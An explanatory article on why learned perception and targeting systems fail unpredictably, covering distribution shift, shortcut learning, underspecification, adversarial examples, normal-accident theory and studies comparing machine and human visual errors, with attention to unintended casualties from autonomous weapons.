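# Unpredictable machine perception and reasoning, and the unintended casualties they can cause

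## What unpredictable machine judgement means

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes mainly from fitting data rather than from hand-written rules. Such systems recognise objects for cars and drones, and some advise people who decide where to use force. Many match people on average but also fail on cases that a person would find easy, and these failures are hard to foresee. *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a Popular Science article by Kelsey Atherton, describes an October 2020 demonstration in which an executive of a military sensor company praised a targeting algorithm's ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same demonstration, the software marked a person walking in a parking lot and a tree as identical targets. The article does not name the company or give a cause for the error.

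One sales video cannot show how often the algorithm made this mistake. But the executive was trying to show the product at its best, and presumably did not expect the algorithm to get the tree wrong.

### Training, testing and deployment

Engineers use machine learning for tasks whose rules they cannot write down, such as recognising a person in a picture from its pixels. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) explain how this works for non-technical readers in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*. Engineers collect examples, each of which pairs an input x (a picture's pixel values, as a long list of numbers) with the correct output y (say, 1 if the picture contains a person and 0 if it does not). They choose a flexible mathematical function, today usually a neural network, with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these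 parameters until the function's outputs for the examples are as close as possible to the correct ones. The resulting model estimates how probable each output is, given the input.

Before training, the engineers set aside some examples as a test set. After training, they run the model on this set and count its errors. They have to measure the error rate because they can't calculate it from theory beforehand, and it applies to new cases only if those cases resemble the test examples. The engineers then freeze the parameters and deploy the model.

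Stadelmann and colleagues use a simple curve to show where this goes wrong. They take eleven points near the parabola y = x², some slightly off because of measurement error, and fit a curve through them. Where the points are close together, the fitted curve follows the parabola well. Where two neighbouring points are far apart, no data constrains the curve between them, and a very flexible function could swing wildly there. It would still return a value that looks like any other. The parabola has one input number and a photograph has millions, so no set of examples comes close to covering the possibilities. Engineers have methods for estimating how uncertain a model is for a given input, but these take computing power and expertise, and many commercial systems lack them. Even a model that has them can give a wrong answer with low estimated uncertainty.

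### Three senses of unpredictability

A system is unpredictable when its designers, testers or users cannot say in advance how it will behave in a given case. The word covers at least three situations.

Some systems give different answers to the same input. A language model usually produces text by drawing one piece at a time at random from the probabilities it has computed, so two runs from the same question can produce different answers. An image classifier with frozen parameters normally gives the same pixels the same label every time. The word "stochastic" in the title of Stadelmann and colleagues' paper can mislead, because a model that is statistical in its origin and outputs can still be perfectly repeatable. Random variation is the easiest kind of unpredictability to study, because a tester can repeat a run a thousand times and record the spread of results, although a rare outcome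 may still not appear.

A system may also meet conditions unlike those of its training and testing, a difference engineers call distribution shift. In *Known Unknowns*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) observes that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop it. Such data are hard to get in war. Popular Science gives the hypothetical example of a robot trained on camera images from the desert glare of the White Sands missile range. The robot then misreads the reflection of a headlight on a foggy morning. Repeating the desert test would not reveal the problem, because the robot would pass each time.

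The third situation can arise in ordinary conditions with a perfectly repeatable machine. Its behaviour follows entirely from its parameters and input, but nobody can work it out without running the system. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, considers it prohibitively difficult to predict reliably how large neural networks will react across varied scenarios, because their workings are opaque. CNAS adds that improving a targeting system helps if the system is merely not good enough, but may make it better at hitting the wrong things if it has learned to aim at them. Interactions between systems can be similarly unpredictable. For example, automated trading programs have set off "flash crashes" in financial markets that the traders overseeing the programs could neither predict nor stop in time.

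Some of the older literature focuses mostly on machines that keep learning after deployment. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to the United Nations talks on these weapons, called it foolhardy to field a system that can alter its own programming, since nobody can retest a machine that is always changing. The reasoning is sound, but Stadelmann and colleagues know of no widely used system that learns this way. Wallach's related point is more relevant today. Each corrected error or added feature can change a system's behaviour somewhere else, and only retesting will reveal where.

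### Predictability, reliability and understandability

Armies traditionally judged a weapon by its reliability, and Wallach thought a separate concept of predictability became necessary only when reliability was no longer enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to uphold the laws of war, distinguishes the two in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). It defines predictability as knowledge of how a weapon will likely function in any given circumstances of use and what effects will likely follow, and reliability as knowledge of how consistently the weapon will function as intended.

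A system can be unreliable but still predictable. If testers find that a targeting camera sometimes mistakes trees for civilians, its users know what error to look for. An unpredictable system can fail in ways that never came up in testing, even if it had a better test record than the camera. For example, an infrared sensor might register the heat of several radiators standing close together, and the software might label them as people. As Popular Science points out, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting was over.

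People also can't tell from a known error rate which cases will go wrong. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a visual inspection system that judges 95% of single images correctly. A large item may need 30 images. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 78.5%, but an inspector can't tell from this figure which images to recheck. Errors on neighbouring images of one object probably occur together, which would lower the figure.

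*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), written for UNIDIR, treats predictability and understandability as separate demands on military AI. A system should do what people expect, and it should do so for intelligible reasons. A system can meet one demand and fail the other. A handler can know very well what a trained dog will do without knowing what goes on inside it, and an engineer can follow every line of a program whose behaviour in a crowded street nobody can foresee. How much predictability depends on understanding is disputed. The advocacy group Article 36 holds that users who don't understand a system well enough can't predict it either. That seems too strong for familiar conditions, where a long track record can be enough. It is much more persuasive for unfamiliar conditions, because a track record gives no guidance about cases unlike those in it, and users can then reason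 only from some grasp of why the system behaves as it does.

A system's predictability and understandability depend on what its user knows and where it operates. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, conclude from the institute's earlier studies that neither quality is static or universally measurable. The same weapon may be predictable on the open sea, where there are few objects, but not in a town, where there are many. Its designer may also foresee behaviour that surprises the soldier who carries it.

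In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) describe the predictability problem as the difficulty of knowing what an AI system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. They argue that even a system free of errors in design and development may produce results that are "formally correct (but unwanted)" and that nobody could foresee at deployment. For instance, a program that flags every vehicle stopping beside a convoy would be correct to flag an ambulance with a flat tyre, and reliability testing would count that as a success.

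*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes that people need to be able to anticipate whether a system will perform well and safely, and that this should take priority over raw performance. On that view, a weaker system with known limits can be preferable to a stronger one whose limits are unknown. Predicting every output is too much to ask, and in a way it would defeat the purpose, since someone who could do that would not need the system.

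The ICRC also notes that nothing is fully predictable, including weapons under direct human control. In UNIDIR's announcement of *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel nonetheless called autonomous systems unique because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". It is doubtful that they are unique, since UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) cites the Chernobyl meltdown and the loss of two space shuttles as catastrophes that happened despite careful design, and none of these involved a learned system. But he is right that users can be sure some failure will happen without being able to say which. Spazian and colleagues note that it may be impossible to blame anyone for a fault that nobody could specifically have anticipated, but that knowing all such systems fail is itself a reason to anticipate harm.

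### Divergence, and its limit

Divergence is a difference between a machine's judgement of a case and the judgement that informed people would make of it. Stadelmann and colleagues give an example from a language model. Someone told the model that a surgeon "who is the boy's father" cannot operate on a boy because the boy is his son, and asked who the surgeon is to the boy. The model answered that the surgeon is the boy's mother. That is the right answer to a similar riddle that is common on the internet, and the model reproduced it even though the question had changed. This is a single reply, and newer models may well get it right, but it shows why such errors look absurd to people and can still be explained by how the model was made.

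Human judgement, however, is not a fixed standard. People disagree with one another and make mistakes, and the ICRC lists their short attention span and narrow field of perception among the weaknesses that machines do not share. Strategic decisions in war also rarely have a single right answer, as Drinkall (2025) accepts in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a study of language models in simulated conflicts. Drinkall therefore measured the models against limits drawn from the laws of war, such as the ban on targeting civilian objects, instead of trying to define the ideal decision.

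Human judgement is better thought of as a range. Two competent officers may differ over whether a distant figure is carrying a rifle or a shovel, and a machine that gives the same answer as either has not diverged in a troubling way. Putting the walking man and the tree in the same class falls outside the range, because no informed person would do it. Divergence is also distinct from error. A machine may depart from human opinion and be right, as when it finds a pattern in more data than anyone could read, and a good decoy may fool both a machine and a soldier. Divergence is dangerous because supervisors tend to expect a machine to struggle where they would struggle themselves, and may not watch the cases that seem easy.

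### Three routes to an unintended casualty

An unintended casualty is a person killed or injured whom neither the designers nor the users of a system meant to harm. UNIDIR distinguishes a failure, which is any loss of intended function and may hurt no one, from an accident, which is a failure that harms people nobody meant to harm, or harms people at a time or place nobody intended. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack, whether or not anyone is hurt.

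Intention is harder to determine for an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The user supplies a technical description, an area and a period of time, and the weapon attacks whatever fits. The ICRC observes that the user does not choose the particular vehicle to be attacked. If a civilian truck fits the description of an armoured vehicle, a weapon that attacks it has followed its instructions but hit something the user never wanted to hit.

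A machine can cause harm by misjudging sensor data that are good enough for an informed person to reach the right conclusion. The case of the person and the tree is one example. In another, an experiment, researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign so that the 3 looked a little like an 8, and a Tesla that was controlling its own speed misread the limit as 85 mph and accelerated. Despite the tape, a human driver would probably have read the sign correctly, or at least doubted an 85 mph limit on that road.

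In other cases the machine works as designed but its data is wrong, and a person with only that data would have made the same mistake. Popular Science describes a hypothetical robot scout that takes its position from a nearby mobile phone tower. An enemy feeds it false information, and it marks the wrong street as safe for soldiers. Old or missing records can cause the same kind of error without an enemy's interference. A better model would not fix this, because the fault is in the data it receives.

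People may also rely on a system for something it does not do. This can happen even when the software is working normally within its operating domain, the stated conditions in which its makers intend it to be used. The ICRC points to accidents in which drivers relied too heavily on car "autopilot" functions with limited capacity. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias matters just as much for decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options while a person formally decides, because a person who approves every recommendation adds little to the decision.

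One death can involve more than one of these routes. Holland Michel described to Popular Science a scenario in which bad data or deliberate deception leads a reconnaissance drone to rate an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. The soldiers who act on the rating do not know it is faulty, and in a fast-moving situation they may not have time to check. Correcting the data would have prevented the harm, and a slower decision might have too. This is one reason investigators of real cases often disagree about the cause, and why legal duties to test a weapon cannot be limited to its software.

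Each kind of evidence on these questions can answer only part of them. Theory can explain why designers miss some failures, but not how often those failures occur. Laboratory comparisons can establish that machines and people err on different cases, though only on the tasks the experimenters chose. Simulations let researchers watch systems make lethal choices without victims, but only in invented scenarios. An accident inquiry can trace how one death came about. Rates of harm in use show how common such deaths are, but usually not what caused them. Tests before deployment can establish an upper limit on the error rate under conditions like those tested.

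## Why designers cannot foresee every failure

If a designer measures a 1% error rate on a test set, statistical theory gives only a weak guarantee about the error rate to expect in use.

### From test error to error in use

Call the distribution of test cases P and the distribution of cases in use Q. Each gives a probability to every set of possible cases. Now take the set of cases that a particular model gets wrong. The model's error rate in testing is the probability of that set under P, and its error rate in use is the probability of the same set under Q. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any set of cases at all. The model's mistakes are one such set, so the two error rates cannot differ by more than the distance:

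error on Q ≤ error on P + distance between P and Q

The inequality also holds for any loss with values between 0 and 1, so a designer can count some mistakes as worse than others. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls a version of it the first result to relate one model's performance under two distributions.

With a test error of 1% and a distance of 0.1, the guarantee is only that the error rate in use will not exceed 11%. The actual rate can come close to that limit. Suppose one in ten images in use shows fog, no test image did, and the other images match the test images. If the model handles fog perfectly, its error rate in use is 0.9%. If it gets every foggy image wrong, the rate is 10.9%. The test error is 1% in both cases, so it cannot be used to predict which rate will occur.

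In practice the bound is often too pessimistic. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) points out that it allows a model's errors to form any set, while a given type of model may only be able to make certain patterns of error. A refined bound accounts for this by considering only cases on which two models of the same type could disagree. But it adds a term for the lowest combined error that any single model of that type could reach on P and Q, and nobody can calculate this term without the correct answers for cases the model meets in use. The simple bound is not much easier to apply, because the total variation distance tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from a finite sample, as the survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) notes. Designers therefore rarely have a reliable number to put into either formula.

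Average accuracy can also hide errors concentrated in one group. A pedestrian detector could be 99.9% accurate and still miss every wheelchair user, if wheelchair users make up one in a thousand of the people in the test set. It would score the same as a detector that made as many mistakes at random. Outside a rehabilitation hospital, where perhaps one pedestrian in ten uses a wheelchair, its error rate would be 10%. The distance between the test and hospital distributions is 0.099, so the bound allows exactly this outcome. A detector that errs at random may also recognise a missed person in the next video frame, but one that cannot recognise wheelchair users will keep missing the same person as the car approaches. Testers can report results separately for each group only if somebody thought of the group beforehand and recorded who belonged to it.

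### Shortcuts

Errors often concentrate like this because the model has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the objects around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape.

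A model could sort those training pictures perfectly by at least three rules: shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data makes shape more correct than the others, although people regard it as the obvious answer. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, could not have used the location rule. A designer can therefore block a shortcut by choosing a suitable architecture, but only after learning that the shortcut exists.

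Real cases are harder to spot. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there. Other networks have failed to recognise cows on a beach because the cows in their training pictures stood on grass. Geirhos and colleagues also retell a story about rats that seemed to tell subtle colours apart in a maze, despite having poor colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint. The experimenters discovered this only by controlling for smell, which required someone to suspect it first.

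Ordinary training does nothing to discourage shortcuts, because it reinforces any feature that reduces error on the examples. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, favours the shortcut in one simple setting. It doesn't follow that every large network will do the same, but the result does show that a shortcut can arise without careless engineering.

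### Many models with the same score

Models learn some shortcuts because relying on the wrong feature helps them fit the training data. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion that they believe is cancerous, and a model trained on photographs of such lesions came to rely heavily on the ink. Every model that fits those data well will tend to have the same fault. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a different problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that pass the same tests but behave differently in use. Some of these models may work well, but the designer can't tell from the test score whether the procedure has produced one of them.

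Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can only reveal that difference. Setting β = 0.3 and D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, as does setting β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of people will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and under 5% with the second. More precise counts from the same early weeks would hardly help to determine which pair is right.

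D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in image recognition by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. Their accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so their scores gave little reason to choose one copy over another.

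The researchers then tested all 50 copies on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs. Average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times what it had been. A copy's score on the ordinary test at best weakly predicted its score on this one. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16% of the images on the ordinary test and 51% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

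Most of the drop in accuracy on pixelated images was common to all 50 copies, so it reflects a weakness of the whole approach rather than the choice of seed. Accuracy on ObjectNet was only about 26%, which gave the models many chances to be wrong in different ways. Even so, the experiment shows that a choice no engineer thinks about can determine which images a model gets wrong.

The same group found a similar effect in a model for diagnosing eye disease. Ten versions that differed only in the random start of their final training stage performed similarly on images from familiar cameras, but their results varied more on a camera type not used in training. A hospital that bought one of the ten could not have known how well it would perform on the hospital's own camera without testing it there.

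### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that these inputs fool deep networks because the networks behave too much like simple linear models. Researchers had at first suspected nearly the opposite, that the networks were too irregular, with pockets of error between the training points.

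A linear model multiplies each input number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker may change each of n inputs by at most e. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds e wherever the weight is positive and subtracts e wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the same way, and the score rises by

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e × n × m

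where m is the mean absolute weight. The largest change to any one input is still e, however many inputs there are, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. If a linear model gives them a mean absolute weight of 0.01, changing each number by 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale, can move the model's score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the standard logistic function, adding 5.9 to a score of −3 raises the probability from about 5% to about 95%, and nobody looking at the picture would see any difference.

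Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, adding or subtracting 1/255 at random typically moves the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than precisely chosen changes of that size. A tester could therefore try random noise for years without finding the problem, and a camera is very unlikely to receive this kind of input by accident. The risk of casualties from such tiny, precisely chosen changes arises mainly where somebody, such as an enemy, is looking for them.

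Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they made every pixel lighter or darker by a quarter of the brightness range, choosing whichever direction increased the model's error. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. The same method also caused errors in neural networks. One network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, and training on altered examples reduced this to 17.9%. The retrained network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%.

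Linearity is a less certain explanation for the failures of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave along a line from an ordinary image to its adversarial version. The two images did not lie in one region where the network acts as a linear function, as they would if the linear account were exactly true. The network was also less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The arithmetic above is still correct for linear models, and many small changes can add up in a network that is not exactly linear, but linearity can't be the whole explanation.

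Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that images contain patterns that people cannot see but that predict the correct label. Models learn these patterns during training because they are useful, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the image.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The researchers altered each training picture slightly so that an existing model would assign it to another class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" even though it looked unchanged, so to a person the new training set seemed full of wrong labels. They trained a new model on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled pictures. It scored 63.3% when the wrong classes had been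 chosen at random, and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label. Guessing would score 10%, and a normally trained model scored 95.3%. Since the visible content of the training pictures was useless or misleading, the new model must have learned something from the invisible alterations that also holds for normal pictures.

If this is right, some machine errors come from using evidence that people lack, and better training on the same images would not necessarily remove them. It also explains why an alteration designed against one model often works on another, because both have learned the same patterns from similar data. An attacker may need access only to a comparable model, not to the one in the weapon or car.

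*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that these patterns are useful features, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) find that both sides are partly right. They trained four further copies of a model from different seeds and checked whether alterations that fooled the original also changed the copies' outputs. Some did, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, while others exploited a blind spot of one particular model. When alterations were made specifically not to fool other copies, slightly rotating, cropping or recolouring the image restored the correct answer about 86% of the time. Ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label about 95% of the time under the same treatment.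 A designer may be able to remove a blind spot by retraining the model, though this may add a new one elsewhere, but the patterns will remain in the data.

The most recent account of adversarial examples is geometric. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated how much of the space of possible images a network would confidently assign to a given class. They repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to the class, then measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For a standard ImageNet network, the images varied in over 130,000 of 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one class. If the region that counts as "cat" fills nearly the whole space, every picture of anything else lies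 close to it.

Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions resisted attack better, as this account predicts. But the measurement begins from noise, so some of that huge number may come from the starting points, and a correlation can't show which property causes the other. Training networks to resist attack has clearly not solved the problem. On small CIFAR-10 images, even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions by this measure, compared with about 10 for real photographs.

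### Normal accidents

The problems discussed so far arise inside the model. A separate argument concerns the whole system around it, and would apply even if designers understood every component well. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this argument in the 1980s to explain disasters such as the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) applied it to weapons.

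1. A complex system has more possible interactions, among its parts and with its operators and surroundings, than its designers can check.
2. Some of the unchecked interactions can turn several minor faults into a serious failure.
3. If the system is also tightly coupled, so that there is no slack between one part and the next, the failure can spread before operators understand it well enough to stop it.
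4. Given enough use, even very improbable combinations of faults will occur.
5. Autonomous weapons are complex and tightly coupled, and they face enemies who search for their weaknesses.

Conclusion: autonomous weapons will have accidents that their designers did not foresee, and careful engineering can make these rarer but cannot eliminate them.

Three Mile Island is good evidence for the first three premises. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but no water could get through because someone had left a valve closed. A repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure valve opened as it should but failed to close, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Any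 of these faults would have been simple to fix if the operators had known about it.

The fourth premise is that even a rare fault is likely to cause an accident if it has enough chances. If a fault has a one in a million chance of causing an accident at each encounter, the chance of at least one accident over a million independent encounters is about 63%. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and its allies flew 41,000 sorties with 60 Patriot air defence batteries deployed, and the batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. A Pentagon advisory board estimated that the batteries had millions of possible chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very low failure rate could cause such deaths.

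The fifth premise is the easiest to challenge because it does not hold for every weapon. Scharre accepts that the risks of an extremely simple autonomous weapon may be manageable if operators use it only in limited and controlled settings. UNIDIR likewise says only that at least some of these weapons would probably be complex and tightly coupled, or be part of larger systems that are.

Scharre's most distinctive point is that weapons running the same software can all make the same mistake at the same time, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. If nobody can stop it, a faulty weapon may keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and others of its type may be doing the same elsewhere. The experiment with 50 networks suggests a partial remedy. Models from different seeds often err on different images, so a military could reduce the chance of a mass failure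 by putting different models in different weapons, though it would then have more separate sets of blind spots to look for.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers, are more hopeful about dangerous technology. These organisations run complex and tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents. They train constantly, keep backups, report near misses, and let the person who knows most about a problem take charge of it. Scharre concedes much of this, noting that accidents in commercial aviation and nuclear power are rare and that the organisations behind the disasters he discusses were not sloppy or lazy.

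The two positions are closer than they look, because any accident with a probability above zero is "inevitable over a long enough time", whether it happens once in ten years or once in ten thousand. A government needs to know the rate before it fields a weapon, and Scharre says that this often cannot be predicted accurately in advance. The argument from reliable organisations is strongest where people have operated the same system many times and learned from near misses, as airlines do every day. An army may use a new weapon in combat only once in a decade, against an opponent who has been working on ways to deceive it. Good organisation would surely still help, but the record of airlines is a poor guide to how much it would help in war.

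### More data and larger models

An obvious objection to the arguments about models is that they apply only to current ones. Larger networks will be trained on far more data, including examples of fog, wheelchairs and cows on beaches, so the surprises should disappear.

The bound at the start of this section shows that more data of the same kind can lower the error on P but does not reduce the distance between P and Q. Different data can reduce that distance if they include the conditions the system will meet. The benefit of scale therefore depends on what the extra data contain, and Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that very large datasets still offer plenty of shortcuts.

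Larger models fail less often, but copies of the same model can still fail differently. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their seed experiment with 30 copies of a bigger network that had first trained on 300 million images. Accuracy on ObjectNet doubled to 52%, and two copies disagreed on 25% of its images, down from 51%. On low-contrast images, however, accuracy varied more among the copies than it had with the smaller network, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 0.8.

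Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested the objection more directly. They compared 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered test pictures in ways that leave the content recognisable, such as changing the colours, overlaying geometric patterns or adding simulated bad weather, and counted the pictures that each model classified correctly before the change but incorrectly after it. This failure rate was 3.2 percentage points lower on average with ten times the training data, and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many parameters.

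Large models usually have large training sets, so the researchers also estimated the effects of data and model size separately. Ten times the data then accounted for only 0.46 points, and ten times the model size for 12.5. By these estimates, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the full range in the study, accounts for about 2 points, while going from the smallest model to the largest accounts for about 27. Data quality seems to matter as well. The most robust model, which failed on 10.3% of the altered pictures, had trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many came close but did no better.

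This is a comparison of existing models that differ in many ways, not a controlled experiment, and it left out attacks that use a model's own gradients. It covers only models from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may well do better. The comparison supports the claim that each further gain of the same size requires another tenfold increase. People still recognised the altered pictures more reliably than the models did.

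Models that answer questions about pictures in ordinary language still rely on shortcuts too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of these models on 124 misleading patterns, in which something that usually accompanies the right answer points to a wrong one. Even the most advanced models of the time frequently relied on such patterns. Further training on artificial examples helped the models handle misleading patterns they had not met before, so this weakness can be at least partly fixed, but it also made them worse overall. This trade-off is awkward for designers because a shortcut is by definition right most of the time, so a model that stops using it may score lower on ordinary tests.

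## Experiments comparing machine and human vision

If a machine and a person each recognise 90% of a set of pictures, they may fail on the same pictures or on entirely different ones. Their accuracy is the same either way, so researchers also compare their answers picture by picture.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced the measure that most of this work now uses, error consistency. Two observers classify the same images, and the experimenter notes only whether each was right or wrong on each image. Their observed agreement is the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. Some agreement occurs by chance. If the observers have accuracies p and q and their errors are unrelated, the chance agreement is

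pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers who are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of images by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Over 1,000 images, each of them makes 100 errors, and they share 55 of these. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about 10, and κ would be 0. If they failed on exactly the same 100 images, κ would be 1.

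The measure, κ, ignores which wrong answer an observer gives, so if one calls a bear a cat and the other calls it a truck, they count as agreeing. Observers with different accuracies can't reach a κ of 1. If one is 90% accurate and the other 60%, κ is at most about 0.29, even when the better observer fails only on images that the worse one also gets wrong. A low κ between people and a weak model therefore partly reflects their difference in accuracy. When both observers make very few errors, κ depends on a handful of images, which is why experimenters usually make the images harder.

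A low κ between people and machines makes a machine's errors easier for people to correct. In the example above, an attentive person checking the machine would miss 55 of its 100 errors if κ were 0.5 and only about 10 if κ were 0. However, a low κ, like any divergence, also makes errors harder to foresee, so it isn't obvious whether it is good or bad for safety.

### Early results

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some pictures were silhouettes or line drawings. Others combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

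In all three experiments, the networks' errors resembled each other more than people's errors did, although the networks were less accurate. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, κ was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the brain's visual system, had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so by this measure it behaved like an ordinary network.

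These networks are now old, but the result casts some doubt on whether giving different weapons different models would stop them all failing together. The highest κ in the study, 0.793, was between two networks of quite different design, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. Under κ, two networks count as agreeing when both misclassify an image, even if their wrong answers differ. The result can therefore be consistent with the finding by D'Amour and colleagues that copies of a single network often gave different answers to the same hard image. If the danger is that every weapon fails to recognise an ambulance, it matters little whether they all mistake it for a truck or some mistake it for a tank.

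*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) tested 146 children and adolescents to find out whether people cope better with distorted pictures only because they have seen more of them. Children aged four to six already outperformed ImageNet-trained networks on distorted pictures, and the researchers estimated that they had needed relatively little visual experience to do so. Like adults, the children relied mainly on shape rather than texture.

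### Distorted images since 2025

The best models have since caught up with people in accuracy on distorted images. The significance of this was unclear at first, because models now train on enormous collections of web pictures that already include blur, noise and other common test distortions. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another covers it with geometric shapes. They compared 58 models with 19 people, who classified distorted pictures in a darkened laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to view each.

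The best models performed about as well as the best people on three of the distortions and far better on the other three. This comparison uses the best model for each condition, whereas a car or drone usually has to rely on whatever model its makers installed. Still, it is strong evidence that models can work well in some conditions that were not in their training data.

Their errors did not become more human-like in the process. κ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in earlier work on older models. Li and colleagues think the models succeed partly by using cues that people don't, very likely including pixels in the background.

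Most such comparisons have the problem that blur of a given strength may hardly bother people, while another distortion of the same nominal strength makes pictures unrecognisable. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, dealt with this by rescaling 65 distortion conditions by how hard people found them. For each condition, they converted people's accuracies to log-odds, averaged them, subtracted the average for undistorted pictures, and divided the result by the standard deviation for undistorted pictures. A score of −3 means people did three standard deviations worse than on undistorted pictures. They sorted the conditions into four bands of difficulty and left out the hardest band, in which people were only guessing.

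Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, resembled people most consistently. Vision transformers, a newer design than convolutional networks, resembled people less than those networks did on moderately hard pictures but more on very hard ones. On very blurred or noisy pictures, the convolutional networks' κ with people was close to zero. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

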